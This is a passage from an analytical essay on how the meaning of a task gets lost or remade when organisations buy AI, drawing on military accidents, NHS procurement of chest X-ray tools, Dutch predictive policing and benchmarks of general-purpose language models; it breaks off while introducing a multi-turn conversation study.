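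It is too early to judge the guidance's results from GAO's cases. The last of the 44 contracts dates from February 2025, and the guidance applies to contracts from solicitations issued from the end of September 2025, 180 days after the memo, and to renewals after that date. The guidance also excludes the intelligence community and national security systems, so it does not cover Maven.

### Defence guidance since 2023

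The Defense Department has been trying to write its own rules for buying AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Department had issued no department-wide guidance and had no timeline for doing so. The Army, Navy and Air Force had no guidance of their own either, although military officials said it would help. The table shows what has happened since.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | The Department publishes a strategy for adopting data, analytics and AI |
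| December 2024 | It issues a plan for managing AI work and assessing its performance |
| May 2025 | It reports that a decision aid for the strategy is still in internal review |
| September 2025 | A toolkit with standard contract language is reportedly still under development |
| December 2025 | Congress orders a team to assess AI models, with a framework due by June 2027 |
| January 2026 | Hegseth orders that the latest models be ready for use within 30 days of their public release |

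GAO considers its main recommendation partly addressed. Its recommendations to the three services remain open, partly because each was waiting for the Department to act first. The Navy, for example, expected to update its guidance within 90 days of the Department issuing an AI strategy.

In January, Hegseth ordered the leaders of seven priority projects to show progress every month and to have prospective users demonstrate the technology within six months (Department of War, 2026). This may reveal misunderstandings better than a long specification would, provided the users can say that the product is wrong and somebody has time to change it.

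The order didn't explain how to write the contracts. Courtney (2026), a US Navy engineering officer, argues in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the new directives set deadlines without giving programme managers the procedures to meet them. Approval to run software on a military network routinely takes three to six months, which is hard to reconcile with the 30-day target. The Air Force has a good guidebook, written with MIT, that takes staff from defining a problem to specifying what the vendor must deliver, but it is informal and offices adopt it inconsistently. Courtney proposes a binding instruction that would require teams to work through a problem-framing exercise before asking for bids. As of April 2026, the Department had a strategy but still lacked the common procedure that GAO had reported missing in 2023.

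### The Patriot losses of 2003

The Patriot, an older American air defence system, shows what can happen when software contains assumptions that its crews don't share. Raytheon built the system, which tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire at them automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In another incident, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile.

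In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the 1970s, recalls asking an engineer at the contractor where the logic for its automatic mode came from. The engineer said his colleagues had adapted it from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there during a nuclear war would have been hostile, and shooting at the wrong object would have mattered far less than missing a warhead. The Patriot, however, had to operate at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft.

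The Army knew about this risk. When it fielded the Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews in writing not to use the automatic mode. Crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and its apparent success gave the Army great confidence in it. By 2003 the Army was training crews to trust the system, even though the original guidance had been right.

The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry report, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot used very broad criteria to recognise anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The criteria were based on the many types available worldwide. They would have been much narrower if based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. As the Tornado began its descent towards its base in Kuwait, its flight path met the broad criteria. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for a missile coming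 straight at them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had trained on generic threats, not on Iraqi ones or on recognising false alarms, and they fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

The term "anti-radiation missile" had come to mean anything that moves like one of the world's anti-radiation missiles and doesn't answer a radio challenge, but the crew saw only the symbol.

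The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Defense Secretary, thought the Patriot's largely automatic way of working suited heavy missile attacks and was a poor match for this war. Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas the Patriots were defending, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Suppose the Army had required the system to shoot down no more than one friendly flight in 10,000. It would have passed, because two losses in 41,000 flights is one in 20,500. The same requirement would have allowed four losses in a month with nine enemy missiles. (Many of those flights never came near a Patriot, so the risk to the ones that did was higher.)

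The Patriot's record looks much worse when mistakes are counted as a share of the times it fired. Nine engagements were against missiles and two were against friendly aircraft, so 18% were mistakes. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, gives a friendly-fire rate of 25% of 12 engagements, apparently because it includes the F-16, at which no Patriot fired. A requirement could use any of these denominators, and an airman and a missile-defence planner might well choose different ones.

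After the Tornado was shot down, commanders tried to add a human check by leaving the batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made them ready. Radar interference then produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant that crews should prepare, and the order reached the batteries unchanged. But they were still in automatic mode, so it amounted to an order to fire, and a launcher fired as soon as it became available. The missile's seeker found no incoming missile and locked on to the F/A-18. Hawley says the officer either didn't know that readying the launchers would lead to a launch or forgot it under pressure.

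### A specification and a meeting of a few hours

The Patriot's developers had not heard enough from its users, according to *Machine Failing*. The Department bought software in a waterfall sequence, writing the requirements first, then moving through design and development to testing, and bringing in operators near the end. By then, changing the basic design was usually too expensive. Hawley recalled testing an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could have changed the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

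The same study describes Aegis, an American naval system. Its developers at the company RCA wrote a requirements document and sent it to the Navy for review. Matt Jaffe, an engineer there, remembered that the Navy then met with them once, for a few hours. Jaffe had used similar equipment in Vietnam and wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. RCA left this out, so operators had to compare altitudes from different moments, sometimes in their heads. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes reported that an Iranian airliner was descending towards them when it was climbing, although Aegis had supplied the correct altitudes throughout. They shot it down and killed 290 people.

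Soldiers had also died in 1991 because of a gap between written assumptions and actual use. A timing error in the Patriot missile system's computer grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for long periods without restarting it. A crew at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, did, and the Patriot failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers.

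These accidents had other causes too. The Tornado's identification system had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about, and a working reply would have prevented the launch whatever the Patriot crew believed about the software. The Patriot battery was also missing communications equipment and one set of identification codes. The US Navy's investigators blamed the Vincennes crew, who were under great stress. The Defense Science Board judged the Patriot's missile defence in 2003 a substantial success, since at least eight of the nine engagements against Iraqi missiles worked. But the cases do show that a system can work as specified and still surprise trained people, with fatal results.

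More requirements won't necessarily preserve a task's meaning. For about 20 years, automated air defence systems had to operate under "positive human control". Hawley says that nobody ever clearly defined the phrase, and that developers and commanders felt they had met the requirement even if it meant little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station".

### Documents for the people who use the model

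Developers also write documents to accompany a model. The best-known type is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). It briefly describes what a model is for, what it shouldn't be used for, and how well it performs on different groups. The storm model's developers might write on its card that the model detects visible roof damage and that nobody has tested it on flooded homes with sound roofs.

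Courtney wants defence contracts to require a model card and a matching card for the training data. His reason is that when one service takes over another's model, the new service's testers need to know how the first service labelled the data. He offers no evidence that anyone who later receives the model would read the cards.

Duke's hospital team designed a similar document for clinicians, based on the labels on medicines and food. *Presenting Machine Learning Model Information to Clinical End Users with Model Facts Labels* (2020), by Mark Sendak and colleagues, includes a one-page example for Sepsis Watch that explains what the score estimates, how the model performed and where staff shouldn't use it. The paper proposed the design but didn't test whether a nurse who saw a red card on the tablet would consult the label or understand it.

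A model card can help only if someone fills it in properly. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues published an analysis of 32,111 cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers most often completed the section on training and were much less likely to complete those on limitations and evaluation, which an operator would probably need most. In 2022, Jonathan Lu and colleagues compared Epic's documents for 12 clinical models with 15 published sets of reporting guidelines. The documents typically covered about two-fifths of the items in the guidelines.

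Evidence about readers is thinner, and some of the best of it concerns engineers. In *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021), Karen Boyd asked 23 participants to think aloud while solving a problem with a dataset she had chosen because it was ethically troubling. Eleven of them had a datasheet, a document describing where the data came from and how people had collected it. They opened it and raised ethical concerns earlier and more often than the others. That is encouraging, but the participants were technically trained and did a single task with the document in front of them. A nurse might receive a label once, during training, and need it on a busy night six months later.

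In *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Anamaria Crisan and colleagues were concerned that documentation for language models mainly suited experts, while analysts with less technical training were increasingly using the models. They had 30 people, including such analysts, think aloud while using ordinary cards and interactive ones that let them try the model on their own examples. An interactive card could help the storm inspectors learn what "damage" meant without reading a definition. They could submit a photograph of a flooded house with a sound roof and see that the model didn't flag it. However, the researchers recorded people's reactions and didn't measure whether they later made better decisions at work.

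Medicine has a better model for such a test. In two randomised trials published in 2009, Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch replaced the small print in drug advertisements with a simple table of benefits and side effects. In one trial, 68% of people who saw the table chose the more effective of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of those who saw the usual text. A buyer of AI could run a similar trial by giving half its operators a label and asking all of them what the model would do in a few difficult cases.

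Even a label that everyone understands is limited, because the developer writes it to describe the product. An inspector could learn from the storm model's card that the model detects damaged roofs and still not know that the agency cares more about families in danger than about roofs. An inspector who did know this would also need permission to depart from the list of red dots.

### What auditors could check

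The federal cases are good evidence that written requirements help buyers hold vendors to account. Maven's officials couldn't enforce weekly deliveries without them, and FEMA couldn't insist on tests that its contract didn't provide for. Requirements also give a buyer something to test against, which GSA lacked with its chatbot. These benefits don't depend on everyone understanding the task the same way.

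GAO didn't set out to measure whether the operators shared the buyer's meaning. Its auditors read contracts and policies and interviewed procurement leaders and the officials who supported each purchase. They didn't, for example, ask a Maven official and an analyst to look at the same images and decide separately which showed a potential target.

Shattuck's experiment with army officers came much closer to measuring this, and its results should worry anyone who relies on paperwork. Every battalion order would have passed an audit for an adequate statement of intent, yet the battalion commanders rejected 15 of the 32 responses.

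## Do people who work across the boundaries help?

People who think that each specialist group remakes the task would bring the groups together, as happened on the factory floor that Bechky studied. They would not expect longer orders to have helped Shattuck's company commanders. An AI buyer can bring the groups together by employing brokers, who explain one specialist group's work to another, or by having developers and operators work side by side. Both options take skilled people away from other work, so whether either is worthwhile depends on what the buyer gains.

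### Choosing a tool for 66 hospital trusts

In July 2023 NHS England, which runs England's public health service, launched a £21 million fund for AI that reads chest X-rays and CT scans. It covered 66 of the country's 124 acute trusts, the organisations that run general hospitals. Twelve regional imaging networks chose the tools. The fund was meant to improve lung cancer diagnosis, clear backlogs and take pressure off staff.

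*Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) studied ten of these networks between March and September 2024. It drew on 51 interviews, observations of 57 meetings and other activities, and 166 documents. It also looked closely at two trusts in each of three networks.

Each network formed a panel to write a specification and score the bids. The panels included radiologists, radiographers and IT specialists, so some future operators had a say before anyone signed a contract. But some panel members doubted that they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart. Each network received between four and nine bids, which contained so much technical material that readers could easily miss something important. Some networks therefore asked members to score only the parts in their own field. This made the reading manageable,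 but one person could approve the clinical evidence and another the IT without anyone asking whether the tool suited the daily work.

Suppliers did little to tailor their bids. Their diagrams of how a tool would connect to hospital systems did not match the local systems described in the buyers' specifications. Panel members might have learned more from a demonstration on their own hospitals' systems.

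Between them, the ten networks chose two of the 16 suppliers that had bid. Each network's choice bound all its trusts, including any whose clinicians would rather have kept a supplier they knew. A radiographer in such a trust might have had as little say as the fishermen in Callon's scallop study.

The networks could choose a tool but had no authority to sign contracts for the trusts. In some networks, one trust handled the contract and the rest agreed to adopt it, while in others each trust arranged its own. Losing bidders also raised queries and legal challenges. The table compares the original plan with the three networks the researchers followed most closely.

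| | Contract signed | Tool in clinical use |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | November 2023 | From December 2023 |
| First network | March 2024 | September to December 2024 |
| Second network | May 2024 | July to December 2024 |
| Third network | September 2024 | January 2025 |

The plan allowed about a month between signing and first use, but these networks needed two to six months. Across the programme, 24 trusts were using the tools by November 2024 and 43 by June 2025.

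### What champions, project managers and suppliers did

Trusts had different imaging systems, so staff often had to connect the same tool separately at each trust. Each trust also had its own forms for approving data use and patient safety, and many were unwilling or unable to accept a form from elsewhere.

Six networks said that clinical champions, clinicians who also understood AI, helped them through these local processes. Project managers arranged meetings, kept the timetable and knew whom to ask for a decision. Where a trust had no project manager, hospital staff did this work on top of their usual jobs, or network staff tried to cover several trusts at once. Suppliers sent AI experts and relationship managers to local planning meetings, which was especially useful if the supplier had never worked with NHS systems. In one trust, the clinical safety officer joined an extended project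 meeting to assess the hazards with the team, which sped up approval.

This work also exposed problems that a supplier's manual would not have mentioned. During its hazard assessment, one trust asked how to make sure that only trained staff used the AI. It could not control access to its imaging system person by person, so it decided to keep a log of trained imaging staff. The trust recognised that a log would be much harder to manage in an emergency department, where more staff use the system and change more often. The supplier could hardly have foreseen this problem, because it depended on the hospital's logins and rotas.

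Eight networks trained staff through "super users", clinicians who learned from the supplier and then taught their colleagues. The supplier's trainers demonstrated the tool on the trust's own system and stressed that staff must finish reading a scan before looking at the AI's result. Some senior clinicians worried about who would be accountable if a condition went undetected. In Carlile's terms, the trainers translated the tool but did not address these stakes.

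Most of this evidence comes from people closely involved in the projects, and Ramsay and colleagues interviewed only a few in each organisation. The networks also differed in experience and IT, so nobody can say how many weeks a champion or a project manager saved. The study ended before the tools were in routine use, so it shows how people got them installed but not whether clinicians came to understand them as the buyer did.

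### Faster reports, but no faster diagnosis

Ramsay, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*, planned a second phase in up to 12 trusts already using the tools. Three of the researchers discussed the results in Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026). Staff generally liked the tools, partly as a second check on their own reading. Where the researchers could measure it, the AI had prioritised about 90% of the images that raised a high suspicion of cancer. But some trusts followed up more patients than before and others fewer, and the researchers could not tell why. Costs fell slightly, and health outcomes improved by a negligible amount.

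The second phase also showed weaknesses in project management. Trusts often moved IT specialists, data managers or even clinicians into the role, and their inexperience sometimes delayed the launch. A buyer who appoints a project manager to speed up the work therefore needs someone who has managed a similar project.

A separate randomised trial tested one of the main uses of these tools, moving suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue. It ran in five NHS trusts from July 2023 to December 2024. University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* reports that the trial included 93,326 X-rays from primary care. According to UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, radiologists reported on X-rays sooner, but the time from X-ray to cancer diagnosis did not fall significantly. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI-based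 chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* that hospitals should not use AI to reorder the queue for X-rays that family doctors request.

The trial changed only the order of the queue. If a hospital's CT scanner is booked up for three weeks, a patient whose X-ray report arrives on Tuesday instead of Friday may still wait almost as long for a diagnosis. The Nuffield Trust researchers likewise saw better results in trusts without serious shortages of CT capacity.

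In Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'*, the official in charge of the NHS programme describes its success in terms of faster reports, with the turnaround for abnormal cases falling from about eight days to four. That figure and the trial's result can both be right, because they measure different parts of the patient's wait. But a buyer who wants earlier diagnosis and accepts faster reports as proof of it has replaced the need with a proxy. The people closest to the work may not notice. NHS staff interviewed for *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* thought that prioritisation had largely achieved its purpose of getting patients to a CT scan sooner. They may have been right about their own service, but staff who see only the patients whose scans the AI has sorted can't know how long those patients would have waited without it.

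### Brokers in the Dutch police

Brokers gained far more influence in the Dutch police, where they ended up replacing the predictions they were supposed to explain. *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021) describes 31 months of fieldwork there, including 565 hours of observation. Waardenburg published the study with Marleen Huysman and Anastasia Sergeeva as *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*.

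Data scientists employed by the police had divided the country into small squares and trained a model on three years of burglaries, car thefts and similar crimes. Every week, a map showed in colour the squares where the model predicted a crime in the days ahead. Local police managers were supposed to use the predictions to allocate patrols, but they didn't want to work with the map. That job went to intelligence officers, who until then had mainly looked things up in police databases. Evaluators from the police academy wanted the intelligence officers to explain why the model expected a crime in a particular place. The data scientists thought the officers could do this without knowing how the model worked.

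At first the intelligence officers simply copied out the predictions, which meant choosing from a drop-down menu 168 times a week. Managers ignored the resulting long lists. The officers then asked the data scientists for a tool that would show the reasons for each prediction, but they got a list of the model's variables that didn't show which ones had mattered.

The officers went through the police records themselves. When a burglar breaks in while the residents are at work, the record gives a range such as 8:00 to 18:00. The officers worked out that the model was using the start of the range, so its "predicted time" was closer to the earliest time the burglary could have happened. This explained why it predicted so many burglaries in the morning. The officers suggested another method, but the data scientists insisted that theirs was the only scientifically proven one.

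The officers had more success with the managers. They asked patrol officers about locks, lighting and parking, and learned that managers wanted short, practical advice. They cut the weekly list from about 28 time slots to five and from about 56 locations to two. The police had built the system in-house partly to control what data went into it, and had left out data about individuals to prevent profiling. But the officers added the names of possible suspects because managers asked for them.

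Eventually the officers stopped relying on the model. They had a spreadsheet tool built so they could find patterns in past crimes and check every calculation, and they based their advice on it. Managers saw a single slide that didn't mention where the advice came from. The head of the intelligence department thought it best to keep such choices from them. Managers usually followed the advice, and the data scientists still believed that the officers were making the model's predictions meaningful.

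The new advice may have been better. Burglaries at the station had fallen by 47% in a year, and managers gave the algorithm much of the credit. But the station won a national award for the largest reduction, and the most extreme result is usually partly due to luck. The fall also came while the officers were still interpreting the model's predictions, so it is weak evidence about the spreadsheet. Nobody tested the officers' choices against the model's, and hardly anyone outside the department knew there were two sets of choices to compare.

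### Could the data scientists have explained the model?

Waardenburg and her co-authors argue that the officers met an "impassable knowledge boundary" because the model was a black box. That is doubtful for this model, which used logistic regression, one of the easier kinds to take apart. If p is the chance of a crime in a square and the x's are its 47 predictive variables, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₇x₄₇

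Each b is a weight that the model learned from past data. To explain a prediction, a data scientist could compare the square with an average one and list the terms that differ most. If recent burglaries add 1.4 to the total and house prices add 0.3, then recent burglaries multiply the odds of a crime by about 4 (e^1.4) and house prices multiply them by about 1.35 (e^0.3).

One intelligence officer said that seeing even the top three variables for each prediction would have helped. Another said that if he could see that a prediction came from past crimes, he would suggest a patrol, and if it came from facts about the residents, he would suggest telling them to improve their locks.

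Such a list would have answered the officers' question, although it shows only how the model reached its number, not why burglars favour a street. If two variables rise and fall together, the model may also split the weight between them almost arbitrarily. The data scientists worked in another building and met the intelligence officers about twice a year, and Waardenburg herself says that this separation hindered contact. More meetings might have got the officers their list, although a larger neural network would have been much harder to explain.

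### Speech therapists and engineers

Two American research projects had more contact between the groups. In both, speech-language pathologists, who treat communication disorders, worked with engineers on AI for remote appointments. For *Why Interdisciplinary Teams Fail* (2024), Yao, Du and colleagues interviewed six clinical and seven technical experts from the two teams, which met only over Zoom.

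The clinicians sorted what patients said and did into categories that followed professional guidelines. The engineers needed categories that a model could learn, and the two sets often didn't match. For example, a clinician might separate two kinds of speech error that an engineer would combine under one label. One participant found it hard to define different types of parental behaviour and thought that clinicians and AI experts both struggled with it. Better explanations from either side would not have been enough, because part of the problem was that nobody had settled how to define the categories.

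The teams made progress by looking at examples together. One engineer labelled part of a dataset and sent it to the clinicians as a template for the rest. Another went back to the recordings because the transcripts didn't make clear who was speaking when people talked over each other. The recordings worked as boundary objects, since each group could use its own categories while pointing at the same moment in a session.

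Some team members acted as brokers because they had trained in both fields or worked on mixed teams before. According to Yao and colleagues, brokers must know roughly where each group's knowledge stops, notice misunderstandings early, and put both sides' terms into everyday language. Noticing misunderstandings is probably the hardest, because two people who use "model" in different senses can agree with each other for weeks. It also helped that whenever one technical expert couldn't tell whether a detail mattered to clinicians, he put it in a category called "other" and asked them, instead of deleting it.

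Participants also warned that every new round of labelling could introduce inconsistencies, so contact between the groups has drawbacks. The study reports what 13 people on two academic projects thought had helped. None of them was buying or selling a product, and despite its title, the study doesn't compare teams that failed with teams that succeeded.

### In-house teams, developers on site and silent trials

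A buyer who wants closer contact can build the system in-house, place the developers with the users, or run a silent trial, in which the model processes real cases but nobody acts on its output.

| Arrangement | What it can reveal that a document doesn't | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house development | How the organisation's own records and routines work | A permanent technical team | The users' needs, if the groups rarely meet |
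| Developers working with users | Habits and exceptions that nobody thinks to write down | Developers' and operators' time at every site | The needs of people and sites they don't visit |
| Silent trial | Faulty connections and errors on local cases | Months without any benefit, and staff to check results | How people react to the output |

Duke's sepsis team and the Dutch data scientists both built systems for their own employer. Duke's team acted on what users told it, while the Dutch team dismissed the officers' objection about burglary times. Sharing an employer made contact easier, but someone still had to arrange it. An in-house team is also expensive. The Dutch team grew from three people to about 20 in five years, though most of them also worked on other projects.

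There is less evidence on developers who work beside users. The NHS suppliers came to meetings but didn't work alongside staff. *When the Machine Meets the Expert* (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2021) follows developers of an AI hiring system who alternated between excluding experts' knowledge from the system and including it. Developers who spend all day with one experienced recruiter may build that person's habits into the software, but if they consult no recruiters, they may build something recruiters can't use.

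A silent trial lets a buyer measure a model's errors before launch. If the storm agency ran its model without using the results while inspectors worked as usual, it could learn that the model misses nearly half of the unfit homes.

Several NHS trusts tested their tools on stored images and then ran them in "shadow mode" before going live. Ramsay and colleagues don't report the results, but local testing can lead staff to change a tool's settings. According to *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, staff at a Singapore clinic lowered the supplier's default alert threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 so that the tool would miss fewer abnormal X-rays. At the lower threshold, it caught 93.2% of abnormal X-rays, but nearly 9% of those it passed as normal were abnormal.

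Silent trials are weakest at predicting what people will do. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a plan to let AI replace the second of two human readers. A single reading takes a radiologist about 25 seconds, and settling a disagreement takes about 132. The AI would save time only if it sent fewer than about 19 extra cases in 100 to be settled (25/132). Researchers can count the disagreements in stored records, but they had to assume that settling one would take as long as it does now. Radiologists might take more or less time when they disagree with an AI than with a colleague. The team also mapped the work with staff at two screening services, which suggests that the two methods complement each other.

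None of these studies compares the arrangements directly. Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease*, reviewed 114 articles on AI in radiology and found gaps in the evidence on how hospitals put such tools into practice. The NHS could now fill some of these gaps. Digital Health's *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS* (2026) reports that the government wants AI for chest X-rays in every English trust by 2029. The first programme left out 58 acute trusts. NHS England could randomly assign each of them an experienced project manager, a supplier's engineer on site or a longer silent trial. It could then compare how soon patients got a diagnosis and how staff said they would handle the same set of difficult cases. With about 19 trusts in each group, the comparison would detect only large differences,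 but a buyer would mostly care about those anyway.

### The extra handoff

Using a broker may lose more of the original intent, because the message has to pass through one more person. Some proposals would add a whole organisation. *Bridging the Gap Between Developers and Implementers in Health AI* (2025) recommends "third-party enablers" to help hospitals with training, monitoring and local governance. More often, people with other jobs do this work. *Ongoing Traversing Boundaries Dance* (Lifshitz Milwidsky, Inbar and colleagues, 2025) drew on 78 interviews in Israeli healthcare and found middle managers working across these boundaries while coping with disrupted transfers of knowledge.

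An extra handoff can be worth having if it improves the others, as with the integrator in the arithmetic of control loss. One Dutch police manager told an intelligence officer, "You lost me at http," which suggests that the manager would have understood little if a data scientist had explained the work directly.

Brokers can also bring people together instead of carrying messages between them. The NHS safety officer sat in the same meeting as the project team, and the speech engineers could ask the clinicians questions directly. In these cases, the groups could still talk to each other without going through the broker. The Dutch intelligence officers, however, were almost the only link between the data scientists and the managers, so neither group found out when the officers stopped passing on the predictions.

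The managers could have detected the change with a simple record. The officers could have noted whether each piece of advice came from the model, their own analysis or both, and the managers could have checked after a few months which source was more accurate. For a fair comparison, they would have had to leave some warnings without a patrol, because a prevented burglary looks the same in the records as a false alarm.

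## Do general-purpose models remove the problem or move it?

Sepsis Watch, nH Predict and the hypothetical roof detector each estimate one thing, which a developer chose before any operator saw a score. A general-purpose language model such as Claude has no target variable for the buyer's task. The buyer licenses the model, an integrator connects it to the buyer's records, and operators type in what they want.

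Using a general-purpose model removes the handoff where the storm developer turned "unfit to live in" into "roof damage". But several organisations now give instructions to the same model, and it may pass parts of the job to other models.

### One request under three sets of instructions

Suppose the storm agency replaces its roof detector with an assistant that runs on a licensed model and can read aerial photographs, flood reports and a list of addresses. An inspector asks it about one street.

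| Instructions | Who writes them | In the storm case |
|---|---|---|
| Training and usage policy | The model's provider | Take care with advice that could endanger people, and divert questions that trip a safety filter |
| Standing instructions | The integrator, usually with the buyer | "Rank homes by visible damage. Never state that a home is unsafe." |
| Request | The operator | "Which homes on Canal Street can't people live in?" |

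The model receives the standing instructions along with the question, but the inspector doesn't see the instructions. Suppose the agency's lawyers asked for the sentence about unsafe homes because a wrong answer could make the agency liable. That sentence forbids the answer the inspector needs. If the model follows it and lists the visibly damaged homes, the inspector may mistake them for the unsafe ones and drive past the flooded homes. If the model answers the question, it breaks a rule that the agency had a reason for. A good reply would explain that the assistant can't judge safety and offer a list of homes with flood reports. Whether the model replies that way depends largely on how the provider trained it to handle conflicting instructions, and the provider may never have heard of the agency.

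The words "visible damage" set the same target as the roof detector's, but the integrator can correct them in a minute by rewriting a sentence. The storm developer would have had to buy $200,000 worth of inspectors' verdicts to train on a better target. This easier correction is probably the best reason to expect less meaning drift from general-purpose models, provided somebody notices that the sentence is wrong.

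The provider's rules can also conflict with the operator's request. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, many questions about biology and cybersecurity go to less capable models if a safeguard flags them. An inspector who asked about bacteria in floodwater might therefore get an answer from a model the agency had never tested. Customers who build their own software on Claude have to configure this fallback themselves, so an integrator could overlook it. This case best fits the view that the parties want different things, since the provider wants to prevent misuse and the agency wants an answer, much as Anthropic and the Defense Department wanted different limits on Claude.

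### Operators who can state their own need

The storm inspectors knew about flooded houses but had no way to make the roof detector include them. With a language model, an inspector could type "include flooded houses even if the roof looks fine". The model could also prompt the inspector to specify whether "damaged" means unsafe or visibly broken, and the answer would supply the missing information just as well as a phone call to the buyer would. People who think operators should adapt the task would welcome this, because the inspectors could make the changes without a developer's help.

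*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI agents can follow a client's brief by giving them 240 freelance projects, such as animating a product or designing the interior of an apartment. A professional had already completed each one, taking 29 hours on average. Human evaluators compared the agent's files with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work.

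In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Import AI's *Fables writes GPU kernels; AI automation; and analog computation* (2026) reported a top score of 16.1% by July. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), scored 41.3%, or about 99 of the 240 projects.

Better test conditions explain little of this rise. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the index's makers had already given agents more time and software when they tested Claude Opus 4.5, which scored only 4%.

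These results favour the loss view's claim that a written brief can convey a task. In 2025 the common reasons for rejecting an agent's work were poor quality, missing parts, unusable files and inconsistencies, and did not include misreading the client.

But the agents received unusually good briefs. The freelancer who had finished each job supplied its brief, and reviewers asked for anything missing. Evaluators received a note to ignore any features the freelancer had added beyond the brief. The index also excludes projects that require talking to the client, and the 2025 prompts included "Do not ask any questions". The index therefore measures how well an agent carries out a settled request, and leaves out the conversation in which people settle it.

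Mazeika and colleagues first tried scoring projects against detailed checklists. They found that work could satisfy a checklist and still fall below professional standards, particularly in design, so they switched to an overall judgement. This supports the view that specialists bring their own meaning to a task, since evaluators could recognise good design more easily than anyone could specify it.

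The index also can't show whether the work suits its user when the user isn't the client. An evaluator can judge whether a client would pay for an apartment's new interior, but not whether the tenant could get a wheelchair through the kitchen. If the storm agency had posted a job for "a map of storm-damaged homes", a reasonable client might have accepted the roof map.

### Text that passes through several models

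Bartlett's volunteers turned an owl into a cat by copying one another's drawings, and researchers have tried similar experiments with language models. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, had models produce a new version of a text and pass it on. They tracked how positive, toxic, difficult and long the texts were, and found "attractors", properties towards which texts drift along the chain. This fits the view that each party remakes the task, because the text moves towards what the model tends to write instead of just losing details at random. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that longer chains of translations distorted the text more, and that mixing languages or models often increased the distortion too.

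Instructions also affect how much a message changes. In an earlier experiment, 15 agents were told to be as accurate as possible and passed a message along accurately. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeated the experiment with and without that instruction and concluded that the instruction had produced the accuracy. This favours the loss view, and a buyer can remedy the loss by adding one sentence that asks for accuracy.

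A larger test, *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), measured how much 19 models damaged working documents from 52 professional fields. Each editing job had an exact reverse. A model might split a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back into one list in date order. A perfect model would restore the original. The test chained ten of these round trips together and scored how closely each document still matched its original.

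The table shows the three best models. Its last column applies Williamson's formula for control loss, assuming every round trip preserves the same share as the first.

| Model | Match after 2 edits | Match after 20 edits | Formula's prediction for 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 56% |

The documents kept more of their content than the formula predicts. One reason may be that the researchers reused some editing jobs, and repeating a job can't remove a detail that is already gone. Still, a document that has lost a fifth of its content is badly damaged, and the errors were severe but few, which makes them easy to miss. Python code was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models returning it almost intact.

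These results favour the loss view, because the instructions were explicit and nobody had a motive to change the content. But the test covers changes to documents, not to what a user wants. Newer models have replaced all three in the table, so a buyer would need to rerun the public benchmark to learn how current ones perform.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

Operators don't always state a whole request in one message. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) found that in about half of the AI conversations it examined, some part of the request appeared only in messages before the last one.

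In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how well models handle instructions that arrive over several messages. They split 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code or solving arithmetic problems into short pieces. Another model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

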